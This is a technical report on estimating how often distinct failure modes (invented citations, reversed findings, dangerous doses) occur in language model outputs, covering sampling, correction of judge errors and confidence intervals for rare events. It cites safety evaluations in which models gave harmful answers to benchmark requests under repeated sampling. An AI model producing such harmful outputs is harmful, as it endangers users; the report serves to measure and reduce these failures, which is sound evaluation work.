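# Estimating how often distinct failure modes occur in a language model's outputs

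## What is being estimated, and from which samples

A language model is a program that writes text by randomly drawing one token (a word or piece of a word) after another, so the same request can produce a different answer each time. Most of the answers may be good, but the few bad ones can fail in different ways. One might cite a book that doesn't exist, while another might recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine. Some kinds of failure can be thousands of times more common than others.

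Estimating how common each failure mode is falls under the statistics of rare events, which developed in other fields. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) mention the prevalence of rare diseases, the accident rate of commercial aircraft and faults in mass production. They took their methods from statistical physics and computational chemistry, and they consider the study of rare events in language models barely begun.

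### From tokens to frequencies

Suppose a tester fixes a model, a prompt and the decoding settings, which are the rules for turning the model's scores into a random draw. (The best-known setting, the temperature, controls how often the draw lands on an unlikely token.) At every step each token in the model's vocabulary then has a definite probability, which depends on the prompt and on the text so far. The probability of a complete output x, with tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, is the product of these:

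p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

The bar means "given", and the last factor is the probability of the token that ends the output. For example, an output of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.01.

The probabilities of all complete outputs add up to 1, and together they form the output distribution. The *target distribution* is the one whose failure rates we want to know. It is defined by a model, a prompt or population of prompts, and the sampling settings. A failure rate is hard to interpret without those settings. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most likely next token, so each prompt has only one possible output and any given failure has a frequency of either 0 or 1 on that prompt. Other settings discard all but the most likely tokens at each step, which can make a rare output impossible.

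A *failure mode* is a defined class of unwanted outputs that one can tell apart from other unwanted outputs. Its *mode frequency* is the probability that one output drawn from the target distribution falls in the class. For a mode A,

f(A) = the sum of p(x) over every output x in A.

The sum has too many terms to compute directly. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of just ten tokens. Each long output is also extremely improbable. If an output has 200 tokens, each with probability one half, its probability is about 10⁻⁶⁰. A failure mode that occurs once in 1,000 answers therefore consists of a huge number of outputs, each of which will almost certainly never appear. The probability of one particular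 bad sentence is easy to compute, but it is a poor guide to the frequency of the failure mode it belongs to. We therefore have to estimate the sum by drawing outputs and having a *judge* (a person, a program or another model) assign each to a failure mode or to none. For now, we assume that the judge makes no mistakes.

The *relative frequency* of a failure mode is its frequency divided by the sum of the frequencies of all failure modes.

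### One prompt, three failures

This report uses one example throughout. A user asks for a short answer to a medical question, with references. In mode A, the answer cites a source that does not exist. In mode B, it cites a real source for the opposite of what the source reports. In mode C, it recommends a dangerous dose. An answer that fits more than one mode counts only under the last mode that applies, so the modes are mutually exclusive. The true frequencies are made up, and a real tester would not know them.

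| Mode | True frequency | Relative frequency | Expected count in 10,000 draws | Chance of no appearance in 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, invented source | 1 in 1,000 | 90.1% | 10 | under 0.01% |
| B, reversed finding | 1 in 10,000 | 9.0% | 1 | 37% |
| C, dangerous dose | 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

All three together come to 111 failures in 100,000 answers.

A failure mode's frequency and its relative frequency, or share of all failures, can change independently, so a report that gives only the shares can mislead. Suppose the developer eliminates mode A and changes nothing else. Dangerous doses rise from 0.9% to 9.1% of failures, and a reader who saw only those percentages might think something had gone badly wrong, even though a user is exactly as likely to receive a dangerous dose as before. The frequency is the number to use when deciding whether a model is fit for release.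 The share helps in deciding which kind of failure to work on, provided one also allows for how much harm each kind does.

### Whether, how often here, how often overall

Reports on model failures can conflate whether a failure is possible, how often it occurs for one prompt, and how often it occurs across all the prompts that users send.

One genuine example shows that a failure can occur, but finding none is weaker evidence that it can't, and how much weaker depends on how many outputs were checked. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without using jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). When Llama-3.1-8B took the most likely token at every step, which gives each request one fixed answer, it answered 1.6%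 of the requests harmfully. When it instead generated 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Those large jumps are a good reason to distrust a test that looks at one answer per prompt. But the 74% measures only whether a request ever produced a harmful answer, not how often. A request that produced one harmful answer in 10,000 counts as much as a request that produced 5,000.

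How often a failure occurs for one prompt is the mode frequency f(A) with that prompt held fixed. Angell and colleagues call the same quantity "query-risk" in the case where there is only one class of harmful output. To get from there to all the prompts users send, one has to average:

F(A) = the sum, over all prompts c, of D(c) × f(A | c),

where D(c) is the share of prompt c among everything users send, and f(A | c) is the frequency of mode A for that prompt. A prompt that fails half the time and that hardly anybody sends may add less to F(A) than a dull one that fails once in 100,000 times and arrives all day long.

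The average also covers the case where only the input is random. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a post by the Alignment Research Center, describes experiments in which the model always outputs its most likely next token. Every f(A | c) is then 0 or 1, and the probability to be estimated is the share of inputs that lead to the unwanted token. Angell and colleagues also study the probability of a rare output, but in their work all the randomness comes from sampling the answer. An estimate from one setting cannot replace an estimate from the other, especially since Angell and colleagues found that an innocuous rewording of a prompt can change its failure rate by several orders of magnitude.

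Yang and colleagues point out that finding a prompt that triggers a failure does not establish how often the failure occurs, and the medical example shows how misleading such a search can be. When the question is worded as the user asked it, invented sources are 100 times as common as dangerous doses. If a tester looking for dangerous doses keeps rewording the question, they may find a wording that produces them in 1 answer out of 20, while invented sources stay at 1 in 1,000. In 200 answers to the reworded question, the tester will see about ten dangerous doses and, four times out of five, no invented sources.

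Every entry in that log is correct, and the log proves that mode C can happen. But its counts apply only to a wording that the tester picked because it fails. If the tester saved only the failures and threw away the other 190 or so answers, the log doesn't give a rate even for that wording, because ten failures out of 200 would look the same in it as ten out of two million.

### Ten thousand draws and a billion users

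The obvious remedy is *direct sampling*, which means leaving the prompt alone, drawing complete outputs independently from the target distribution, and counting how often each mode appears. Direct sampling often misses rare modes, as the last column of the table shows. A mode with frequency f fails to appear in n independent draws with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nf) for small f. With 10,000 draws, this probability is e⁻¹ (37%) for mode B and e^(−0.1) (90%) for mode C. In one run out of three, neither mode appears, and the only failure the tester sees is invented sources.

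In the one run out of ten where a dangerous dose does turn up, the tester will estimate its frequency at 1 in 10,000 or more, at least ten times too high. So 10,000 draws can only give an estimate for mode C that is zero or far too high. A mode with frequency f appears on average once in every 1/f draws, as Yang and colleagues note, but one appearance is not enough to measure a rate. For a probability of about 1 in 100,000, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate that roughly a million samples are needed, which would contain about ten cases.

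An event with an expected count of one can still fail to occur. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues take a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, and set the chance of at least one harmful output a day equal to the expected number, which is 1. That approximation works only when the expected number is well below 1. Here the chance is 63%, and no harmful output occurs on 37% of days, just as mode B is absent from 37% of the test runs. Their broader point still holds, because real use involves far more than a million queries.

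In September 2026 OpenAI said that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to a Russian news agency report, ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). If each of them sent one request a week, with the same failure rates as the medical question, the weekly responses would contain 1.2 million invented sources, 120,000 reversed findings and 12,000 dangerous doses. Nine out of ten test runs would not have shown the dangerous dose. Most requests are nothing like the medical question, so the true totals could be much lower or higher. Liu and colleagues count messages instead of users. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a 2025 figure that is probably too low by now, a behaviour with a probability of one in a million would occur about 2,500 times a day.

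The mismatch between what testers can sample and what users will sample also affects training. ARC considers a behaviour so harmful that even one occurrence would be unacceptable. If the model runs on many more inputs after release than it saw in training, developers can't rely on training to make the behaviour rare enough, because training can't correct a failure that never came up. For most failures the standard is less strict, and a developer needs a rate to weigh against the harm. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that an estimate that is too low can hide a real failure mode, while one that is too high raises false alarms or sends auditors to the wrong place. With several modes, both errors can easily occur together, as they did for the tester whose log contained many dangerous doses and no invented sources.

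Four main methods estimate the frequencies from samples. Direct counting samples from the target distribution and takes the fraction of samples in each mode as its frequency. Importance weighting, which both Angell and colleagues and Yang and colleagues use, samples from a model that fails more often and corrects for this by weighting each output by its probability under the target divided by its probability under the model that produced it. Multistate reweighting, the method of Dorman and colleagues, pools samples from several distributions and weights each sample against the mixture of all of them. Reallocating samples during generation, which Liu and colleagues adapted from physical simulations, draws every token from the original model but copies partial answers that seem likely to fail and discards some of the others, adjusting the weights so that the estimate stays right on average.

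## Sorting outputs into failure modes and correcting the judge's errors

In the medical example, the list of failure modes was given and the judge made no mistakes. In practice, a tester has to write the list, and any judge will mislabel some answers. For rare modes, these two problems can distort the estimated frequency far more than random sampling error does.

### Drawing up the list

A written list with exclusive labels puts each failing answer in exactly one mode, so it needs a rule for answers that fail in two ways. The medical example assigns these answers to the last mode on the list that applies. Suppose four in ten of the answers with a reversed finding (mode B) also cite an invented source (mode A). If the tester switched to the first mode that applies, those answers would move to mode A, and the frequency of mode B would fall from 10 to 6 in 100,000 even though the model hadn't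 changed.

With overlapping labels, an answer gets every label that fits. Invented sources then occur in 104 of 100,000 answers and reversed findings in 10, and no tie-breaking rule affects either number. But the 111 bad answers now have 115 labels, so a report has to specify whether a "share of failures" is a share of the labels or of the answers.

Both kinds of list contain only the failures that somebody thought of. A tester can instead collect failing outputs and look for groups among them. One way is to use a program that turns each output into a list of numbers (an embedding), with similar numbers for outputs with similar meanings, and then searches for clusters. Another is to ask a language model to sort the outputs.

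How finely to divide the failures is partly a matter of choice, and it can change which failure looks most common. If the clustering splits invented sources into ten equal groups by type of publication, each group has a frequency of 10 in 100,000, and reversed findings are tied for the most common failure. Splitting a mode this way doesn't change the shares of the other modes, but leaving outputs out does. Many clustering programs set aside outputs that fit nowhere as "noise". If half the invented sources end up there and the tester ignores them, the total falls from 111 to 61 in 100,000, and the share of reversed findings rises from 9% to 16%, even though their frequency is still 10 in 100,000.

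Tidying a list of failure modes can also delete the ones that a safety tester cares about. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a language model built the list of failures under instructions to merge synonymous labels, give each case one label for its dominant failure, and drop tiny one-off labels. These rules make the list readable, but the last one would usually remove a dangerous dose, because 95% of the sets of 10,000 answers that contain one contain only one.

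Automatic clusters are also less reliable than a chart of them suggests. *FailureScope* (2026) grouped test tasks mainly by which models failed them, which worked better than grouping them by their text. The 25 resulting clusters scored 0.119 for separation on a scale from −1 to 1, and 278 tasks were in one cluster until a second pass split it in two. *ProbeLLM* (2026) varied the settings of its clustering program and checked whether pairs of failures stayed together. The average consistency was between 0.55 and 0.82, depending on the model under test. The paper calls this stable, which may be fair for finding the main themes, but it is a weak basis for estimating frequencies. When *TRUE* (2026) repeated its search for failure modes on small subsamples, it found similar sets of modes each time but ranked their importance less consistently.

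Language models that sort from scratch vary a lot from run to run. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, gave eight frontier models the same 100 customer comments, ten times for each of three questions, such as the top five reasons for giving feedback. They measured "theme churn":

churn = 1 − 2M / (K₁ + K₂),

where K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of themes in two runs and M is the number that match. Two lists of five with two themes in common have a churn of 0.6. The averages ran from 0.62 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Some of that comes from the strictness of the matching: in a repeat with Fable, the churn was 0.55 under the main rule, 0.36 under a looser one and 0.81 under a stricter one.

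A fixed list of themes helped far more than any choice of model. With Claude Opus 4.8 and 1,000 comments, churn was 0.77 when the model grouped the comments itself and 0.10 when it used a stored list. When a theme appeared in two runs, its counts differed by 24% on average without the list and not at all with it. The counts matched with the list because the system had also stored every comment's label and only had to look it up. Bagal and colleagues point out that rebuilding the list could make the results unstable again, and that stable results can still be wrong.

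Using embeddings to build the list of failure modes may make it more consistent from run to run. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026) generated lists of software-engineering categories five times with each method. The lists from an embedding-based method generally varied less than those from a method that relied more heavily on a language model.

### Finding modes in one half, counting them in the other

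Fixing the list of failure modes in advance also prevents a bias that arises when a tester finds and counts the modes in the same sample. A rare mode then gets onto the list only if it appeared in that sample, so its count is never zero.

Suppose the model has 1,000 further failure modes, each with a frequency of 1 in 100,000. About 95 of them will appear in 10,000 answers, nearly all of them only once. As with the dangerous dose, the tester will estimate each mode that appears once at ten times its true frequency, and won't list the 905 or so that don't appear. The tester's estimate of the total failure rate will be about right, but it will be spread over far too few modes.

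Clusters can also form around coincidences. If three of the ten invented sources happen to be papers in the same journal, a clustering program may treat them as a separate failure mode, whose estimated frequency won't replicate in the next sample.

The remedy is to split the sample. The tester searches the first 5,000 answers for modes, defines each one, finalizes the judge's instructions, and then counts in the other 5,000 without changing the definitions or instructions. The tester will find about 49 of the 1,000 rare modes in the first half. Two or three of those will appear again in the second half, and the rest will have a count of zero. The individual estimates are still crude, but on average they equal the true 1 in 100,000. Failures that fit no definition go under "other", and the frequency of that group measures how much the list is missing. Here it is nearly 1%.

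Splitting the answers leaves fewer for finding failure modes and fewer for counting them. Swapping the halves and averaging the results would recover some of the loss, but each half would then produce its own list of failure modes, and matching the lists is the problem Bagal and colleagues ran into. Drawing more answers is usually easier. If a tester rewrites a definition after looking at the second half, that half becomes discovery data, and the tester needs a fresh sample for counting.

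### One mode and an imperfect judge

A judge can miss a failure or flag a good answer. Its *sensitivity* for a failure mode is the probability that it flags an answer in that mode, and its *specificity* is the probability that it doesn't flag an answer outside that mode.

If reversed findings occur in 1 in 10,000 answers, a million answers contain 100 of them. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 flags 90 of these. With a specificity of 0.999, it also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other 999,900 answers, or about 1,000. Of the 1,090 flagged answers, 92% are therefore false positives. The raw flag rate is 1.09 in 1,000, about 11 times the true frequency, even though the judge classifies 99.9% of all answers correctly.

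In general, if f is the true frequency, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, the flagged rate r is

r = Se × f + (1 − Sp) × (1 − f).

Solving for f gives

f = (r + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges. In the example, it gives (0.00109 − 0.001) / 0.899, or 1 in 10,000, which is the true rate.

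The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags have nothing to do with the truth. As J approaches 0, the formula divides by almost nothing and the estimate becomes useless. That isn't the problem here, since J is 0.899. The problem is the numerator, which subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a tiny mistake about the specificity ruins the result:

| Sensitivity the tester assumes | Specificity the tester assumes | Corrected frequency, per 100,000 |
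|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (correct) | 0.9990 (correct) | 10 |
| 0.8 | 0.9990 | 11.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.9991 | 21.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9989 | −1.1 |

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, show that for a closely related estimator, a small error in the assumed sensitivity changes the estimate f / (1 − f) times as much as an equal error in the assumed false positive rate (1 minus the specificity), where f is the failure mode's true frequency. For reversed findings, the error in sensitivity changes the estimate 10,000 times less.

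The corrected frequency can be negative even when the tester knows both error rates exactly. In 10,000 answers, the judge will raise 10.9 flags on average, 10 of them false. In 35% of runs it raises fewer than 10, which makes the corrected frequency negative. Lee and colleagues set negative values to zero. That is reasonable for a single report, but averaging many such estimates gives too high a figure, because the negative values that would have offset the overestimates are gone.

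None of this matters much when failures are common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security vulnerabilities in add-ons for AI agents, using a classifier with a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2%. The classifier flagged 26.1% of the add-ons, and correcting for its errors raised the estimate to 26.5%, because misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. But if only 1 add-on in 10,000 were vulnerable, the same classifier would still flag 5.8%.

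Pinterest estimates a low rate every day when it measures how often users see content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that when the true rate is 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false. They therefore tune the judge's prompt mainly to avoid false positives, and they treat a sudden rise in the measured rate as suspect until they have relabelled the same items. Their rule of thumb is to start correcting once the false positive rate reaches a tenth of the measured rate. For reversed findings, the false positive rate is more than nine tenths of the measured rate.

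The same arithmetic applies to the tail-risk results described earlier. Angell and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if a model judge scored it at 0.75 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. If that judge wrongly flagged 1 safe answer in 10,000, then 63% of requests would have at least one flagged answer among 10,000 answers each, even if the model never failed. The judge is probably better than that. For Olmo-3-7B, only 17.9% of requests had any flagged answer, so if false flags fall evenly across requests, the judge wrongly flags at most about 1 in 50,000 of that model's answers, though it could do worse on other models' answers.

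### Where to spend human labels

To measure a judge's specificity, people have to label some of the answers it judged. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to account for the uncertainty that a limited labeled sample adds to the corrected estimate. Its judge decided whether pairs of items from different peer reviews were similar, and was right on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The analysis then redrew the data and both error rates at random 10,000 times, applied the correction each time, and used the spread of the results as the confidence interval. But with only 94 examples, one extra mistake changes the specificity by about one percentage point, which is over 100 times the frequency of reversed findings.

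Estimating that frequency to within 50% (one standard error) would take about 500,000 good answers with human labels. But if people labelled 500,000 random answers, they would find about 50 reversed findings, and counting those would give the frequency to within 14%. Lee and colleagues work out when it is better to use human labels to correct a judge than to measure the rate directly. For a rare failure, their condition is roughly that the judge's false positive rate must be lower than the frequency of the failure.

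Having people check only the flagged answers takes much less work. Out of a million answers, they would read the 1,090 that were flagged and confirm 90 as failures. Dividing 90 by the judge's sensitivity of 0.9 gives an estimate of 100 failures per million, with no need to know the specificity. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which measured how often police crash reports document harm to a pregnancy, takes a similar approach. It treats the ordinary correction as meaningless at a rate near 1 in 1,000, so it applies the correction only to reports selected by an earlier step, where cases are about a thousand times as common.

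In the example, the judge missed 10 failures among the 999,000 answers it did not flag, too few to find by reading at random. The tester therefore has to measure the judge's sensitivity on failures from another source and hope that they resemble the ones in the sample. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), the judge caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns in a deployed system of agents that handle transactions. If such a judge flags nothing, no formula can recover the true rate. If it does flag something, correcting the flagged rate gives only an order of magnitude, because the one-fifth figure refers to patterns and the flagged rate refers to single turns of a conversation.

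People also miss cases, especially rare ones. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, ran an experiment on a medical labelling platform. They kept the overall share of positive cases at 20% and varied how many positives appeared in the examples that came with feedback. Labellers missed fewer positives when those examples were a balanced mix. Someone checking outputs for reversed findings could likewise add known cases to the set.

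### Several modes at once

With several modes, the judge can also put a failure in the wrong one. A *confusion matrix* lists how often each true class gets each label. Here is an invented one for the medical example, where each column adds up to 1:

| Judge's label | True A | True B | True C | No failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, invented source | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.0002 |
| B, reversed finding | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
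| C, dangerous dose | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.0001 |
| None | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.9996 |

If 100,000 answers include 100 with invented sources, 10 with reversed findings and 1 with a dangerous dose, the judge applies label B (reversed findings) to 0.05 × 100 + 0.70 × 10 + 0.05 × 1 + 0.0001 × 99,889 answers, or about 22. Only seven of these are reversed findings. About ten have no failure, and five are invented sources, because mislabeling even a small share of a common mode can greatly inflate the count of a rare one. The judge applies label C (dangerous doses) to about 11 answers instead of 1, so dangerous doses seem to make up 7.4% of failures when they make up 0.9%.

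The leak also explains why correcting each mode separately can go wrong. If the developer eliminated invented sources, the count for label B would drop from 22 to 17 with no change in reversed findings, and a specificity for mode B measured before the fix would no longer apply. The matrix handles all the modes together. If t is the list of true frequencies, o the list of observed ones and M the matrix, then

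o = M t, and so t = M⁻¹ o.

Lee and colleagues tested this on simulated review scores in six categories, with 1,000 items and 200 human labels. The simulated judge was biased toward the middle of the scale. It put 312 items in "weak accept" when the true count was 250, and the correction reduced the estimate to 265. For "strong reject", the true count was 50, the judge's raw count was 40 and the corrected estimate was 54.

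The inversion fails when the judge can hardly tell two modes apart. Suppose the judge labels 60% of answers with invented sources and 50% of answers with reversed findings as "invented source". If a is the true share of invented sources among these two kinds of answers, the observed share is 0.5 + 0.1a, so the correction multiplies every chance fluctuation by ten. A true share of 91% should produce an observed share of 59%. With 110 such answers, an observed share of 62% would not be unusual, but the corrected shares would be 120% for invented sources and −20% for reversed findings. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rarely used categories before correcting. Here the sensible course is to report the two modes as one, since the labels contain almost no information about the difference between them.

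Correcting the judge's errors can change how common categories are relative to each other, even when none is especially rare. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) corrected the labels on 2,977 British police logs. Signs of mental ill health fell from 29.4% of incidents to 22.9%, and signs of substance misuse from 12.8% to 5.0%. Signs of mental ill health therefore went from being about twice as common as signs of substance misuse to more than four times as common.

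### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects a judge without estimating its sensitivity or specificity. The judge labels a large sample, and people label a small one that the judge has labelled too. The tester takes the flagged rate in the large sample and subtracts the average amount by which the judge exceeded the human labels in the small one. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels:

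f = human rate in small sample + λ × (judge's rate in large sample − judge's rate in small sample).

With λ = 0 the estimate does not use the judge, and with λ = 1 it is the same as in the original method. The tester picks the λ that gives the estimate the least variance.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods on human votes between pairs of chatbots. Each pair had about 400 to 500 votes, and the methods used the human labels for a random 10% of them. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% confidence intervals from PPI++ were 0.27 to 0.30 wide and contained the true win rate about 90% of the time. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is most of the possible range from 0 to 1.

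Those win rates were close to one half, and the lowest rate in the paper's simulations was 10%. The variance formulas give much worse results for reversed findings. The original method has about ten times the variance of the human labels alone, because it adds the noise from all the judge's false positives. PPI++ avoids this by setting λ to about 0.08, but then its variance is only 7% lower than that of the human labels alone, however many answers the judge labels. For rare failures, reducing the judge's false positives helps far more than improving the formula. If the false positive rate were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the reduction in variance could reach 81%.

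Shen and colleagues instead estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, and restrict the error rates to a range that the human labels make plausible. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% on two real datasets, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped answers by the judge's confidence. But if the range is wrong, more data doesn't remove the resulting bias.

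The methods also differ in what must stay the same between the answers people labelled and the answers under test. The Rogan-Gladen formula still works if failures become more or less common, provided the judge's error rates don't change. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased under the same conditions. However, Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge's error rates can differ sharply between models, so measuring them once and reusing them for every new model can make the formula's estimates wrong. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers and 0.09 for Gemma 3's. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the Rogan-Gladen formula with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. PPI++, with separate human labels for each model,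 correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, and its interval also missed the true value.

A tester checking whether a new version of a model produces fewer reversed findings therefore needs human labels on answers from both versions. Answers from a model deliberately made more likely to fail also need human labels, and a single false flag among them can carry a very large weight.

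## Counting modes in independent samples, including modes not yet seen

Direct sampling needs neither the model's probabilities nor a second model, so researchers check more elaborate methods against it. Dorman and colleagues call it the state of the art for rare complete outputs because they found no other method to compare theirs with.

The draws have to be independent, so each one needs fresh random numbers and no access to earlier answers. Reusing a random seed or returning a cached reply breaks independence. Sampling at temperature zero does too, since a hundred answers may then be identical.

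### Counts and intervals

Suppose n answers contain a invented sources, b reversed findings, c dangerous doses and g good answers. These counts follow a multinomial distribution:

P(a, b, c, g) = n! / (a! b! c! g!) × f(A)ᵃ × f(B)ᵇ × f(C)ᶜ × f(good)ᵍ.

Each count on its own is binomial, with mean nf and variance nf(1 − f). For a rare mode the variance is almost the same as the mean, so a count that averages 10 has a standard deviation of about 3. The counts are negatively correlated because each answer counts toward only one mode, but this hardly matters for rare modes. The correlation between the counts for invented sources and reversed findings, for example, is −0.0003. The tester can therefore calculate an interval for each mode separately.

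The textbook 95% interval, the Wald interval, is the observed rate p̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) as the standard error. If the count is zero, so is the standard error, and the interval shrinks to a single point. The Wilson interval avoids this by computing the standard error at each candidate frequency f instead of at the observed rate. It contains every f for which

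|p̂ − f| ≤ 1.96 × √(f(1 − f)/n).

The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower end is the frequency at which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the frequency at which a count at least as low would occur 2.5% of the time.

Here is what the three give for a fairly typical run of the medical example, with all frequencies per 10,000 answers:

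| Mode | Count in 10,000 | True frequency | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, invented source | 10 | 10 | 3.8 to 16.2 | 5.4 to 18.4 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| B, reversed finding | 1 | 1 | −1.0 to 3.0 | 0.18 to 5.7 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| C, dangerous dose | 0 | 0.1 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.8 | 0 to 3.7 |

Researchers who have studied the Wald interval generally don't recommend it for small counts. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, prefer Wilson or a simple Bayesian interval, and find Clopper-Pearson wider than necessary. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also settles on Wilson for yes-or-no data. But Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates in their main simulation uniformly between 0 and 1, so very few were close to 0.

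For rare modes, the methods differ in *interval coverage*, the share of runs in which a method's interval contains the true frequency. With 10,000 draws, the interval coverage for reversed findings is 63% with Wald, 92% with Wilson and 98% with Clopper-Pearson. For dangerous doses it is about 10%, 90% and over 99%. Wilson fails for dangerous doses whenever one turns up, because a single hit puts the lower end of its interval at 0.18 in 10,000, above the true 0.1. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that the interval coverage of Clopper-Pearson almost never falls below 95%. Clopper-Pearson needs about 40% more draws for the same precision, according to McGrath and Burke's *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021). The extra draws seem worthwhile for a failure that could hurt somebody.

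With three separate 95% intervals, the chance that at least one misses its true rate may be as high as 15%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% among the modes so that all three intervals hold at once with at least 95% confidence. For invented sources, this modestly widens the Clopper-Pearson interval from 4.8–18.4 to about 4.0–20.5 per 10,000.

### When nothing turns up

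Setting (1 − f)ⁿ, the chance that a mode stays out of n draws, to 0.05 and solving for f gives the largest frequency that is still compatible with an empty sample at the 95% level:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. This is the *rule of three*. No dangerous doses in 10,000 answers means an upper bound of about 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the true frequency. (The 3.7 in the table is higher because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error at each end.)

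The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that risks aren't necessarily low just because red-teamers identify none. With independent draws, we can at least put an upper bound on the failure rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. A model that handles all of them safely could still fail on up to 0.57% of such prompts, and even that bound assumes that the 520 are roughly a random sample of the prompts that matter.

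Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change a tester's view of the failure rate. If the rate is either 1 in 1,000 or half that, a clean run of 520 prompts is 77% as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so it barely distinguishes them. The evidence is even weaker for dangerous doses, where 10,000 clean answers are 95% as likely at 1 in 100,000 as at 1 in 200,000. But when failures are common, a clean run is strong evidence. At a rate of 1%, 520 clean prompts are more informative, by Kaur's measure, than one observed failure.

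All of these estimates require n, the number of samples. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a developer who reports "0%" without a denominator or rounding convention hasn't established that the count was zero. The choice of n also matters. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, sampled each prompt 100 times at temperature 0 but only 20 times at temperature 0.8, reasoning that intermittent failures appear sooner when answers vary more. For estimating frequencies, the allocation should be reversed, because the 100 answers at temperature 0 may be near-copies, while finding no failures in 20 varied answers is still consistent with a failure rate of 14% on that prompt.

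A sample with no failures also gives a lower bound of zero, however many answers it contains. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, can get a bound above zero without having to sample a failure by chance. They steer a search towards harmful partial answers and add up the probabilities that the original model gives them. Any one complete answer has a negligible probability, but the probability of a partial answer includes all its possible continuations, so the sum can be large enough to be useful. The sum can't exceed the true frequency, provided the judge is right and an answer that has turned harmful stays harmful. The second assumption is reasonable for instructions on building a weapon, but less so for a reversed finding, which the next sentence might correct.

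### How many draws

The standard error of an estimated frequency, as a fraction of the frequency itself, is √((1 − f)/(nf)). To bring this down to a chosen value r, a tester needs

n = (1 − f) / (r² f)

draws. For r = 20% and a frequency of 1 in 10,000, that is about 250,000. Invented sources need 25,000 draws and dangerous doses 2.5 million. The expected number of hits is 25 in every case, because precision depends on the number of failures seen and hardly at all on the number of answers it took to see them.

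McGrath and Burke choose the sample size to meet a target margin of error, which is 1.96 standard errors. For a rate of 1 in 10,000 and a margin of 40% of that rate, they calculate a sample size of 240,000 draws with the Wald formula and 340,000 with Clopper-Pearson. They consider margins between 10% and 50% sensible.

The formula requires the frequency that the tester is trying to estimate. One way around this is to fix the number of hits instead and keep drawing until, say, the 25th reversed finding appears. If that happens at draw N, then 24/(N − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the frequency, with a relative error of roughly 20% whatever the true frequency. The tester also needs a limit on the number of draws, since reaching the 25th hit may take a very large number.

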